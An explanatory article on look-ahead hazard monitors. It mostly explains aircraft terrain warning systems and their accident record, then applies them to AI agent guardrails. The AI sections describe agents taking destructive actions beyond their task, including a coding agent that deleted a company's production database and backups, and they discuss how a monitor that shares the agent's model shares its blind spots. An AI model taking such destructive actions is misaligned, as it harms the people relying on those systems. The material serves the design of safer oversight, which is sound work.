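# Independent look-ahead hazard monitors for autonomous agents, and the lessons of aircraft terrain warnings

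## What is a look-ahead hazard monitor?

A look-ahead hazard monitor predicts where the actions of a pilot, a controller or a computer program are leading, and warns or intervenes if it predicts danger. It does not choose the actions. The best-documented example is the terrain warning system on an airliner, which compares the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead and sounds an alarm if the two meet. Airliners carry similar monitors for collisions with other aircraft, and researchers are now building them for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

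The crash of Trans World Airlines Flight 514 on December 1, 1974, before most airliners had terrain warnings, shows the problem. The Boeing 727 was descending through cloud towards Dulles International Airport, outside Washington. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew was qualified, the aircraft was in order and the radio beacons for the approach were working within tolerance. The aircraft was at 7,000 feet, with 44 miles still to fly, when the controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," the captain told the first officer, according to *Boeing 727-231*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The approach chart required at least 3,400 feet on that stretch. The captain noticed this figure during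 the descent, but after discussing it the crew concluded that the clearance released them from it. The aircraft struck the western slope of Mount Weather at an elevation of about 1,670 feet, 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

One instrument on Flight 514 did respond to the mountain: the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground directly below the aircraft. It set off a horn at 100 feet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*. In the transcript in *Landmark Accidents Cleared for the Approach*, from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, the horn first sounds at 11:09:14, the captain calls for power at 11:09:20, and the aircraft hits the mountain at 11:09:22. At the speed on the flight recorder, it travelled at most half a nautical mile in those eight seconds.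 A sensor that points straight down warns late of a slope because it measures only ground that the aircraft has already reached.

In aviation, this kind of accident is called controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which a working aircraft under its crew's control unintentionally flies into ground, water or an obstacle. The definition in the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval* (2000), a guide to fitting terrain warnings, adds that the crew lacked "sufficient or timely" awareness to prevent it. The definition therefore includes crews who notice the danger too late, like this one, as well as those who never do.

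The cockpit crew were discussing what their clearance allowed. A second system could have warned them without settling that question. It would have used the aircraft's position and a terrain map to project the current path forward, find the ridge across it and sound an alarm while there was still room to climb. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) describes such a flight with the system on board. The crew hear "terrain, terrain", apply full thrust, pitch up and climb clear, and they can work out afterwards how they misread the chart.

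The FAA notes that the NTSB concluded that even a device like the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) would have averted the crash. GPWS, the first generation of terrain warning, relies mainly on the radio altimeter and also uses the rate at which the aircraft's height above the ground is decreasing. The later generation, the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), adds a stored terrain map and a look-ahead function.

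### The parts of a monitor

Every look-ahead hazard monitor has five parts: a source of information, a prediction, a definition of danger, an alert threshold and an authority to act.

A monitor's source of information limits which hazards it can detect. The horn on Flight 514 relied only on the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, and no calculation from that height alone could have revealed a ridge a mile ahead. According to the FAA guide, a TAWS takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation or the flight management computer and combines it with a database of terrain and airports.

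The monitor predicts where the agent is heading, which for an aircraft can be as simple as extending its present path. The prediction's horizon is how far ahead it reaches. If the horizon is too short, the warning comes too late to use. A longer horizon can cause unnecessary warnings, because the pilot has more time to turn or level off before reaching the hazard and may have planned to do so all along.

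The definition of danger determines which predicted futures are bad. For a TAWS, these include hitting the ground and clearing the terrain by less than a required margin. The alert threshold is a separate choice. Two monitors with the same definition of danger and the same forecast could sound at different times, one a minute before the predicted impact and the other twenty seconds before. Designers can also set more than one threshold. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA's general guidance on cockpit alerts, separates a caution, which the crew must notice at once, from a warning, which they must also act on at once. Where to put the threshold depends partly on how much harm an unnecessary reaction would do. Kuchar and Yang's *Survey of Conflict Detection and Resolution Modeling Methods*, which covers aircraft on course to collide with each other, includes the drawbacks and benefits of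 avoidance actions among the things a designer has to model.

Authority is what the monitor may do with its prediction: advise, block an action, or take control. Terrain warnings on airliners only advise, and the pilots make the aircraft climb. Some fighter aircraft have an automatic ground collision avoidance system that pulls the aircraft up by itself, and Young suggests that similar technology could reach airliners. Blocking is of little use in the air, because an aircraft keeps moving even if the monitor blocks a command. It suits software much better, because a computer that does not run a command usually stays as it was.

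### How a monitor can be wrong

FAA guidance distinguishes two kinds of unwanted alert by their cause, though pilots often call both false alarms. A false alert comes from a fault in the alerting system or its sensors, such as a position error that places the aircraft over a hill that is really ten miles away. A nuisance alert occurs when the system is working as designed but the situation does not call for an alert. For example, a crew may get one while flying in clear daylight towards a hill they can see and are about to turn away from. Better data can prevent false alerts, but preventing nuisance alerts requires a change in the system's design or in the way people fly.

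The opposite error is a miss, in which the monitor gives no alert for a real hazard. An alert that comes too late to help is hard to classify. The horn on Flight 514 sounded before the impact, but counting that alert as a success would ignore the crash.

Precision and recall measure a monitor's overall performance. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real hazards that trigger an alert. Designers can usually trade one for the other by changing the alert threshold, since a lower threshold catches more hazards but also triggers more unwanted alerts.

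Precision also depends on something outside the monitor, the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs among all the cases the monitor checks. Take some invented figures. A monitor checks 10,000 approaches, and 10 of them are really heading for a hillside. It catches 9 of the 10, a recall of 90%. It also flags 1% of the harmless approaches, which is its false-positive rate, and that makes about 100 unwanted alerts. Of 109 alerts, 9 are right, so precision is about 8%. Now let 100 of the 10,000 approaches be dangerous and leave the monitor exactly as it was. It gives 90 correct alerts and 99 unwanted ones, and precision rises to 48%. In general:

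precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A very good monitor for a rare hazard can therefore still be wrong most of the times it sounds. For the same reason, accuracy, the share of all cases a monitor gets right, is a poor guide to its quality. If 10 of 10,000 approaches are dangerous, a monitor that never sounds is 99.9% accurate even though it misses all 10.

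### From aircraft to AI agents

A chatbot's language model produces text, and a person decides whether to act on it. An AI agent connects the same kind of model to software tools. The model writes a request, such as to run a command, edit a file or send an email. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request. Each request is a tool call, and one task can take dozens of them with nobody watching. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy and use tools to reach goals.

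A safety filter on a chatbot looks for harmful text. *DreamGuard* (2026) points out that when the output is an action on an outside system, the check has to establish whether the action is safe. The text of a harmful command can look ordinary. Developers call such checks guardrails, and most guardrails now used for agents examine each action only as it comes up.

Suppose a company tells an agent to free space on a server whose disk is nearly full. The agent lists the largest folders and finds one that nobody has changed for weeks. Its next tool call would delete that folder. But the folder holds order records that another service on the same machine reads to send invoices on the last night of each month.

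A reactive guardrail evaluates a proposed action based on the present situation. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder to free disk space. The agent has permission to delete it, no running program has it open, it is not part of the operating system, and deleting things is a normal way to free space. The guardrail allows the deletion, which frees the space but causes a problem at the end of the month.

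A predictive guardrail forecasts an action's consequences before judging it. Here, it predicts that the invoice service will start on the last night of the month and find no records, and that nobody will be able to restore them because there is no backup. The guardrail compares that forecast with a rule, such as one against breaking other services, and stops the deletion or attaches a warning to it. The FAA guidance similarly lists both reactive and predictive warnings for windshear, a sudden change in the wind.

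The terms "reactive" and "predictive" for agent guardrails follow *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which gives examples close to this one. In one observed case, an agent setting up a project changed the version of the Python programming language that the whole machine relied on. The project could then run, but package managers and critical services depended on the old version, and recovery could mean reinstalling the system. In another example, an agent deletes old logs, which leaves later audits with nothing to trace. Deleting old logs would have been the natural alternative for the agent with the full disk.

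Their guardrail has the same five parts as a terrain warning. It takes in the state of the screen, the task, the recent steps and the proposed action. A world model, here a language model used to predict how an action will change the environment, describes the action's immediate effect and the likely later ones. Written safety policies define danger. The guardrail turns predicted violations into a risk score and compares it with a threshold. If every action the agent has proposed scores too high, the agent must propose again.

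However, the guardrail can't predict a hazard if it lacks the relevant facts. If nothing it reads connects the folder with the invoices, it will predict that the action only tidies the disk, much as a TAWS would miss a mountain missing from its map.

The meaning of the horizon also changes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures it in agent actions, so a horizon of one covers the action under review and a horizon of three also covers the next two. Those actions might take a second or an afternoon, and the date on which the invoices fail doesn't depend on how many steps the agent takes.

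A deletion in April 2026 shows how little time there can be to stop an agent. A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live data. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reported that a single call to the hosting provider's software deleted the database and every backup. The episode took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage afterward. A warning on someone's screen would have helped about as little as the horn on Flight 514 did. To prevent the loss, a monitor would have needed the authority to hold the call before it ran.

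### Two meanings of "independent"

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) became far rarer while terrain warnings were spreading through airline fleets. Could look-ahead monitors do something comparable for AI agents, and under what conditions? Much depends on whether the monitor is independent of the system it checks, and "independent" has two senses.

A monitor is independent as a component if it runs separately from the system that chooses the actions, keeps working if that system fails, and cannot be switched off by that system. An engineer can confirm this from a wiring diagram or a list of running programs.

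It may also be independent in its errors, so that whatever causes an error in the main system does not cause one in the monitor too. Separate hardware does not guarantee this. A TAWS can sit in its own box and still take its position from the flight management computer. If the crew are navigating by the same computer and its position is wrong, the TAWS has the same wrong position. This is a common-cause failure. Under the FAA guidance, designers should look for any single failure that could disable both a function and its alert.

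Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in one task out of 100, and its monitor caught nine in ten of the harmful actions in a test that other people wrote. If the monitor catches the same share of the agent's own mistakes, harm gets through in one task out of 1,000. If it shares the blind spots that cause those mistakes, the rate rises towards one in 100, and the monitor adds cost and reassures people while preventing very little harm.

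This kind of sharing is easy to build into AI agents. Zhao and colleagues by default use the same language model to choose the action and predict its consequences, which keeps their comparisons clean, though they also try pairs of different models. Even if developers run the two roles as separate programs on separate machines, a model that overlooked the invoice service when it chose the folder may overlook it again when it forecasts the result.

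## How does a terrain warning system decide that a flight path is dangerous?

Don Bateman, an engineer at a company that later became part of Honeywell, developed GPWS in the late 1960s, after a series of crashes in which working airliners flew into terrain, killing hundreds of people. Studies in the early 1970s concluded that such a device could have prevented many of these crashes. In December 1974, less than three weeks after Flight 514 hit Mount Weather, the FAA required GPWS on large turbine-powered airliners. *EGPWS* (Jensen, 2000) describes how the system later gained functions and spread to more types of aircraft.

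Bateman had no satellite navigation and no digital map of the world's terrain. GPWS instead combines the radio altimeter's reading with the aircraft's vertical speed, its airspeed and the positions of its landing gear and flaps. It sounds when the combination is one that a safe flight rarely produces. Five of the modes in Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot’s Guide* (2011) warn of the ground in this way:

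| Mode | Condition | Spoken alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descending too fast for the height above the ground | "Sink rate", then "Pull up" |
| 2 | Ground below rising quickly towards the aircraft | "Terrain, terrain", then "Pull up" |
| 3 | Losing height just after take-off or after breaking off a low approach | "Don't sink" |
| 4 | Too close to the ground with landing gear or flaps not set for landing | "Too low, terrain", "Too low, gear" or "Too low, flaps" |
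| 5 | Below the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent to the runway | "Glideslope" |

Each mode triggers an alert when the aircraft crosses a boundary on a graph. In Mode 1, the axes are descent rate and height above the ground. A descent of 3,000 feet per minute is routine at high altitude, but at 500 feet it leaves ten seconds before impact. In Mode 4, with the landing gear and flaps up, the boundary rises from 500 feet at 190 knots to 1,000 feet at 250 knots, because the crew of a faster aircraft has less time to react. After take-off, Mode 4 sets a minimum clearance at 75% of the aircraft's recent height above the ground, up to a limit, and never lowers it during the climb. An aircraft that climbs more slowly than the land rises beneath it will therefore trigger an alert, even if the gap closes too gradually to trigger Mode 2.

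Mode 2, the mode responsible for detecting mountains, relies on how fast the radio altimeter's reading is falling. Like the horn on Flight 514, it cannot respond to a mountain until the aircraft is already above the slope. The steeper the slope, the less distance remains by then.

GPWS can also fail to warn a crew who lower the landing gear and flaps and descend at a normal rate towards a point three miles short of the runway. Mode 4 gives no warning because the aircraft is configured for landing, Mode 1 gives none because the descent rate is normal, and Mode 5 can't give one if the aircraft isn't receiving a glideslope signal. Honeywell cautions that in these circumstances the basic modes may give little or no advance warning of steeply rising terrain.

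Making the modes more sensitive would not have solved this. A system without navigational information has to use the same compromise setting everywhere, as Muller, Conner and Johnson (2002) point out in *Terrain data retrieval system*, a Honeywell patent application first filed in 1995. That setting can produce nuisance alerts over the hills near one airport and give too little warning at another.

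### From position to alert

In 1996, Honeywell's enhanced GPWS (EGPWS) added a map to the existing GPWS modes. Regulators now require both on airliners. The European standard, EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.010 Required Functions and Interfaces* (2013), lists forward-looking terrain avoidance alongside the older ground proximity functions. The US equivalent is the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2012), which the agency revised in *Technical Standard Order (TSO)-C151d, Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2017).

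A TAWS first establishes where the aircraft is, from its latitude, longitude and altitude, and where it is going, from its track over the ground, speed and angle of climb or descent.

The system then looks up the terrain in a database that divides the world into cells and stores the elevation of the highest ground in each. The FAA recommends cells of 30 arc seconds, about half a nautical mile from north to south, within 30 nautical miles of most airports, and smaller cells close to runways where the terrain makes them necessary. Cells can be much larger over oceans and remote areas. Honeywell's database also includes runways at least 3,500 feet long and, in the regions it has catalogued, man-made obstacles at least 100 feet tall.

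Storing each cell's highest point is cautious because it treats the whole cell as being that high. Near an airport, however, a hill that shares a cell with a runway makes the runway appear too high, so Muller and colleagues correct the cells around runways. They also note that some of the digitised maps behind such databases used averaging methods that cut off sharp peaks, which is dangerous because it makes terrain appear lower than it is. Bateman told AIN (2008) that the look-ahead calculation was easy compared with the database, which still contained errors after years of rework.

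Next, the system projects two volumes of airspace ahead of the aircraft, one for cautions and a shorter one for warnings. Honeywell calls them ribbons. They start a quarter of a nautical mile wide and spread by three degrees to each side, or more in a turn. They also extend below the flight path, so the system also reacts to ground the aircraft would clear by too little. If the stored elevation of a terrain cell reaches into the caution ribbon, the crew hear "Caution, terrain". If it reaches into the warning ribbon, they hear "Terrain, terrain, pull up", and "pull up" repeats until the conflict ends.

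How far ahead should the ribbons reach? Muller and colleagues derive the caution distance from a turn. They assume that the pilot might bank 30 degrees at any moment, and they allow one turning radius for the turn itself, another for clearance at the top of it, and ten seconds for reaction:

look-ahead distance = distance flown in 10 seconds + 2 × turning radius

turning radius = speed² / (g × tan 30°)

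Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 knots the turning radius is about 1.6 nautical miles. Two radii plus the 0.7 nautical miles flown in ten seconds come to just under 3.9 nautical miles, or 55 seconds' flying.

The radius grows with the square of the speed, so at 400 knots the same formula gives 9.2 nautical miles. Honeywell's engineers capped the distance at 4 nautical miles to avoid nuisance alerts about such distant terrain, but this gave the crews of the fastest aircraft less time, with 40 seconds at 360 knots. In *Ground Proximity Warning System* (2009), Conner and Johnson propose replacing the fixed cap with the distance the aircraft will travel in 60 seconds, and using that distance whenever it is smaller than the formula's result. This happens above roughly 275 knots, and the crew still have a full minute. At 400 knots, the 60-second distance is 6.7 nautical miles.

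An alert has to come between two limits, and the FAA standard gives both for descending flight. Suppose an aircraft far from an airport is descending at 4,000 feet per minute. It loses 200 feet if the pilot takes three seconds to respond, and another 278 feet during a gentle pull-up. To level off with 500 feet to spare, the crew need the warning by 978 feet above the terrain. But a pilot who intends to level off 1,000 feet above the terrain would normally start to do so at 1,800 feet, so a caution above that height would interrupt a safe descent. The alerts therefore have to come between 1,800 and 978 feet, a band that the aircraft crosses in about 12 seconds.

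Manufacturers must also show that their equipment would have warned the pilots in time in 13 real accidents, including the crashes near Buga, Colombia, in 1995 and on Guam in 1997. For each accident, they replay the flight path, assume the pilot responds one second after the warning, and check that the aircraft clears the terrain. In separate tests for nuisance alerts, the equipment must stay silent during normal approaches to nine airports, including Quito, Kathmandu and Juneau, even when the aircraft strays slightly from the published path.

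### One ridge, two kinds of warning

For example, an aircraft might be flying level at 250 knots, far from any airport, toward a ridge that rises one foot for every two feet forward and crests 600 feet above the aircraft's altitude. According to Honeywell, a caution typically comes 60 seconds before the conflict and a warning 30 seconds before. The aircraft covers 7.7 km in 60 seconds and 3.9 km in 30.

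If the aircraft had only a downward-looking radio altimeter, it could measure heights only up to 2,500 feet, according to the FAA standard. On this slope, the ground is 2,500 feet below the aircraft when the impact is 5,000 feet (1.5 km) away, which leaves 12 seconds. The actual warning would be shorter, because this figure assumes that the alarm sounds at the first reading, before the system has measured how fast the gap is closing.

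The table compares these warnings. Its last column assumes the recovery in the FAA's tests, in which the pilot reacts after one second and pulls up gently into a steady six-degree climb.

| Alert | Time before impact | Distance | Height gained by the original impact point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAWS caution | 60 s | 7.7 km | about 2,500 ft |
| TAWS warning | 30 s | 3.9 km | about 1,150 ft |
| Radio altimeter at best, slope of 1 in 4 | 24 s | 3.0 km | about 900 ft |
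| Radio altimeter at best, slope of 1 in 2 | 12 s | 1.5 km | about 350 ft |

The crest lies a little beyond the original impact point, so the aircraft has a few more seconds to climb. With only the radio altimeter's warning, it is still about 120 feet too low when it reaches the crest. With the TAWS warning, it clears the crest by almost 700 feet, and the pilot could respond ten seconds later and still clear it.

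On the gentler slope, the older sensor does nearly as well as the TAWS warning. It does worse on steep ground, and a cliff would give it almost no time. *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), which the airline association IATA based on Honeywell's data, cites studies finding that alerts in the last five seconds come too late for the crew and aircraft to respond effectively.

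### Close to the runway

A system that treated all nearby ground as a threat would sound on every landing, so TAWS allows less clearance as the aircraft nears the runway. The clearance that instrument procedures require over obstacles also falls, from 1,000 feet en route to 500 feet in the airport area and 250 feet on the final approach. The FAA sets the TAWS thresholds below these figures so that the system should alert a crew well below the published path but not one flying on it. In level flight, the system must alert at 700 feet of clearance en route, 350 in the airport area and 150 on final approach. In a descent, the thresholds are 500, 300 and 100 feet.

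The look-ahead distance also shrinks as the aircraft nears the runway. In Conner and Johnson's example, the limit falls linearly from 8 nautical miles, when the aircraft is 15 nautical miles from the runway, to 0.75 when it is 2 away. At an approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft flies 0.75 nautical miles in 19 seconds, so even the outer boundary, which triggers cautions, is less than a third of the usual minute ahead.

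This reduces protection where crews often need it. According to the FAA, about a third of CFIT accidents happen on final approach, with the aircraft correctly set up for landing and descending at a normal rate. Most GPWS modes give no warning in that situation.

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) uses the runway's position to detect when an aircraft is too low for its distance from the runway. Honeywell's version, the terrain clearance floor, is an invisible surface around each runway in the database. It starts close to the runway, rises to 400 feet above the ground at 4 nautical miles, stays at that height until 12, and reaches 700 feet at 15. An aircraft on a normal three-degree approach is about 1,270 feet above the runway at 4 nautical miles, far above the floor. If it sinks through the floor, the crew hear "Too low, terrain", even with the landing gear and flaps down. A crew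 descending to a point three miles short of the runway would now get an alert.

An aircraft approaching a plateau runway from over a valley could be lower than the runway and still be a thousand feet above the valley, so its height above the ground would look safe. Honeywell therefore added a second floor, which is based on height above the runway and extends 5 nautical miles from it.

Both floors depend on the runway being in the database. If it is missing, the system treats a normal landing as a descent toward terrain with no runway, which can trigger unwanted alerts. To avoid these, Honeywell tells pilots to switch off the look-ahead and clearance-floor functions within 15 nautical miles of such a runway, but this also removes the protection they provide.

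### Which inputs the crew share

The terrain database is the part of a TAWS most clearly separate from the crew's navigation. Honeywell forbids pilots to navigate by the terrain display, so a database error should not also have led them off course. But aircraft with the same version of the database share its errors.

A terrain warning system can have its own source of position data or share one with the aircraft's navigation system. The FAA requires satellite positioning for TAWS, except on airliners, which may use other sources alone. Some Honeywell units contain their own satellite receiver. Others take their position from the flight management computer, which risks a common-cause failure. IATA advises airlines to feed satellite data directly to the EGPWS. Even then, if the crew's navigation also relies on satellites, a fault in the signals can affect both the navigation and the warning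 system.

Mode 5 uses the same glideslope beam that the crew follow, so it can warn them when they drift below the beam but can't detect that the beam is leading them to the wrong place. The system also depends on the crew's own actions, because it uses the landing gear and flap positions they set as evidence that they mean to land. That evidence is misleading if they are preparing to land in the wrong place.

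The radio altimeter is more independent, because it measures height above the ground directly and needs neither a map nor a position. It can also fail, so newer EGPWS versions check it against the other inputs. If the aircraft's altitude and the terrain database imply 10,000 feet of clearance but the radio altimeter shows 2,000, the system rejects the radio altimeter's reading. The FAA also requires the look-ahead function to keep working if the GPWS modes fail, unless the fault is in something they share, such as the power supply or a sensor.

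Altitude was a harder input to separate. A barometric altimeter measures air pressure and converts it to altitude using a setting the crew enters. Near sea level, a setting error of 10 hectopascals shifts the reading by about 270 feet. Very cold air also makes the altimeter read too high. If the TAWS used the same reading, it would compare the wrong altitude with its terrain map, and a crew flying too low because of a bad setting might get no warning.

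Honeywell's system uses geometric altitude, an estimate that combines satellite altitude with several other figures. These include pressure altitude corrected for temperature, and altitudes based on the known elevation of the departure runway or on radio altimeter readings taken during the approach. The system gives more weight to the figures it estimates to be more accurate, and discards any that differ too much from the satellite altitude. A wrongly set altimeter therefore has little effect on the result.

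Geometric altitude also helps where crews set their altimeters to read zero on the runway. If the system compared that reading directly with a map of heights above sea level, it would place an aircraft near a 2,000-foot-high airport 2,000 feet too low, possibly underground. However, if the satellite altitude fails, the EGPWS uses only the corrected barometric altitude, and the crew's altimeter setting can again give the monitor the wrong height.

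### The 2003 software

Honeywell released a major update, version 218, in 2003. IATA reports that the update lengthened the look-ahead distance by 12.5%, which would have produced earlier terrain alerts in a quarter of the accidents studied. In the patents' 250-knot example, this would extend the look-ahead from 55 seconds to about 62.

Other changes restored some of the protection near runways. The terrain clearance floor now began a quarter of a nautical mile from the runway, instead of between half a nautical mile and one nautical mile. It also rose twice as steeply over the first mile, so an aircraft about to land short would get an earlier alert. Previous versions had ignored terrain near an airport if it was less than 400 feet above the runway. The new version lowered that limit to 200 feet where the data were good enough.

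At the same time, Honeywell made the older, downward-looking modes less sensitive to reduce nuisance alerts, which it could do because the map now provided the earlier warning. Controllers routinely direct aircraft to fly 1,000 feet above the terrain, and a passing hilltop could set off Mode 2 at that height. The update confined Mode 2 to below 950 feet above the ground, or below 789 feet within 10 nautical miles of a runway in the database. It also lowered the ceilings of Mode 4 and tightened the check for false radio altimeter readings.

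Many of these improvements work only if the aircraft supplies the EGPWS with satellite position and altitude, along with estimates of their accuracy. An airline also has to install the new software. Years after the software was released, the FAA issued a bulletin telling operators about the improvements.

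## How much did terrain warnings reduce accidents?

CFIT was once the leading cause of death in commercial aviation. It became rare on airliners while terrain warnings were spreading. The warnings very probably prevented many crashes, but the number is hard to estimate because nobody ran a controlled trial, and navigation, training and approach procedures improved over the same decades.

### The first generation

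Researchers could compare accidents before and after the US requirement of December 1974. *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) used NTSB accident data and pilots' confidential reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. It examined both GPWS and the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, which runs on air traffic control's radar computers and alerts the controller when an aircraft is too low. The controller then has to radio the crew.

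The review concluded that the two systems had "dramatically reduced accidents" and found no evidence that false or nuisance alarms had caused one. But when both systems were in use, the fall in accidents doesn't show how much each contributed. It also includes the effect of anything else that made flying safer after 1974.

Honeywell's engineers later told AIN that, by their calculations, an aircraft with no terrain warning had about a one in a million chance of a CFIT accident on any flight. With GPWS the chance fell to one in 3 million, and with EGPWS to one in 30 million. By these estimates, GPWS prevented two-thirds of the accidents, and EGPWS prevented nine-tenths of the rest. The figures come from a manufacturer, and the risk varies with where an aircraft flies, but they provide a baseline for judging the later accident record.

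### Judging crashes that had already happened

In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. The NTSB asked the FAA to examine EGPWS and to require it if it proved effective. The FAA commissioned two studies of past accidents from the Volpe Center, a research institute of the US Department of Transportation. The studies found that EGPWS could have prevented 95% to 100% of the accidents they analysed, according to the FAA's final report on TAWS to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry (Potter, 2006, *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*).

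A study of smaller operators gave a much lower figure. In 1998 the FAA proposed requiring EGPWS on commuter and charter aircraft with turbine engines and at least six passenger seats. In *Estimating the Expected Effectiveness of Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, Mortimer and von Thaden (2000) found 15 CFIT crashes in the NTSB's data on operators of such aircraft from 1983 to 1998. They gave 26 experienced pilots brief narratives of the crashes and asked how likely the crews would have been to avoid them with EGPWS. The median answer was 59%. If that applied to every crash, EGPWS would have prevented about nine of the 15.

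The two results may differ partly because Volpe's figure is for crashes the equipment *could* have prevented, while the 26 pilots estimated what *would* have happened and so had to allow for crews who reacted too late or not at all. The studies also covered different crashes.

Pilots' judgement is useful for this second question because they know how crews behave under pressure. It is less reliable on whether the alert would have sounded in time, because that depends on the exact flight path, which a brief narrative may not give. Replaying the recorded path through the equipment, as manufacturers do for certification, answers that better. The pilots also knew that every flight had ended in a crash, which could have made them too pessimistic about the crew or too confident that a warning would have prevented the crash. A larger panel of pilots would not have increased the sample beyond 15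 crashes.

Both studies covered only crashes that had happened without EGPWS, so they could not reveal accidents the system might cause, for example if crews relied on it and paid less attention to their altitude. The results gave the FAA good reason to expect a large benefit, but only later accident records could show whether it occurred.

### The record with TAWS

The FAA issued its TAWS rule in March 2000. It applied to new turbine aeroplanes from March 2002 and to existing ones from March 2005. Many operators fitted EGPWS before they had to. Before the 2005 deadline, AIN reported that aircraft with EGPWS had made more than 60 million flights over seven years without a CFIT accident. Pilots had also reported dozens of cases where the system had probably prevented a crash.

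In May 2006, Potter wrote that no US-registered aeroplane with TAWS had ever had a CFIT accident. The claim covered airlines, commuter and charter operators, and private flights. Unofficially, the FAA's accident investigators knew of no such accident anywhere in the world. Potter also put the "safety benefit" in US commercial aviation at 95% or more, but this was the share of US airline passengers and crew who flew with TAWS, not the share of crashes that TAWS prevented.

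The best-known worldwide figure comes from *Aviation Safety*, an article by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. It reports that the CFIT accident rate had fallen by a factor of seven since 1998, and that almost 99% of flights were on aircraft with "some form" of terrain warning. Its source is Airbus's accident statistics for 1958 to 2017, which cover Western-built jets.

"Some form" includes the original GPWS, which many airliners already had in 1998, so the 99% does not show how many aircraft gained a warning system during those years or how many moved from GPWS to TAWS. Airbus plots its CFIT rates as ten-year averages. If ICAO took its figure from such a graph, the starting date of "1998" stands for 1989 to 1998, which was mostly before EGPWS existed.

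Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares accident rates by aircraft generation instead of by year. The third generation, which entered service from 1980, has had 87% fewer fatal CFIT accidents per flight than the second. Airbus credits this to the combination of TAWS, electronic cockpit displays and flight management systems. The third generation also began flying 16 years before Honeywell introduced EGPWS, and US operators had to fit TAWS to older aircraft too. The 87% therefore reflects other differences between the two generations and the periods in which they flew, as well as any effect of TAWS.

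The most recent counts depend heavily on which aircraft they include. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents to large commercial jets from 2016 to 2025, only one of them a controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). Boeing's regional accident counts and rates imply about 285 million departures in that decade.

Boeing leaves out turboprops and aircraft built in China or the former Soviet Union. IATA (2026) includes turboprops, and it records only one CFIT accident in 38.7 million flights in 2025. In that accident, a turboprop crashed in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, killing 48 people. Over the decade, however, CFIT made up 16% of the fatal accidents in IATA's data, compared with 3% in Boeing's.

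This gap is weak evidence of the effect of TAWS, because turboprops are a poor comparison group. They had about four times as many accidents of all kinds per flight as jets in 2025, and they tend to serve smaller airports, which often have less equipment to guide a landing.

### What else changed?

The same decades brought several other changes that should have reduced CFIT even if nobody had built a terrain warning.

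Navigation improved first. On older airliners, pilots worked out their position from dials and radio beacons. Flight management systems and electronic maps then showed it directly, and satellite navigation later made it more accurate. Crews need terrain warnings less often when they know where they are.

The way crews fly approaches also changed. In an older technique called "dive and drive", the crew descend quickly to a minimum altitude, level off, and repeat this at each step towards the runway. If they forget to level off, nothing in the procedure stops the descent. Modern equipment can calculate one continuous descent path to the runway, even at airports without a glideslope beam, and the NTSB considers a continuous descent safer.

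From the 1980s, airlines also adopted crew resource management as standard training. It teaches pilots to share information and challenge each other's mistakes. Air traffic controllers had their own low-altitude alerts.

Comparing CFIT with accidents as a whole roughly allows for general progress in safety. IATA's accident rate for all causes fell from 3.72 per million flights in 2005 to 1.32 in 2025, a little under threefold. ICAO's sevenfold fall in CFIT covers different years and aircraft, but the gap suggests that something reduced CFIT in particular. TAWS is an obvious candidate, but so are better navigation and better approaches, which also act mainly on CFIT. This comparison cannot separate their effects.

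The aircraft with TAWS were not a random sample either. Operators who bought EGPWS before the law required it may have been more careful or better funded. The US rule also exempted firefighting, crop spraying and some parachuting flights, and did not cover helicopters. Some of these aircraft routinely work close to the ground, so leaving them out makes the equipped fleet look safer even if the equipment has no effect.

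TAWS on US airliners must also include a terrain display, which crews can use long before any alert. AIN reported that some pilots refused a heading from air traffic control because the display showed it would take them dangerously close to terrain. Such a flight would count in favour of TAWS in accident statistics, even though the look-ahead alarm never sounded.

### What can a count of zero show?

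A record of no accidents is only as informative as the number of flights behind it. Suppose the true chance of a CFIT accident is p on each flight. The chance of making N flights without one is then (1 − p)^N. To find the highest plausible value of p, statisticians usually ask at what accident rate a clean record this long would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

This is the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the rule to several lengths of record and compares the results with Honeywell's estimates.

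| Flights without an accident | Highest plausible accident rate | Honeywell's estimate at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | No warning system |
| 9 million | 1 in 3 million | GPWS |
| 60 million | 1 in 20 million | None |
| 90 million | 1 in 30 million | EGPWS |

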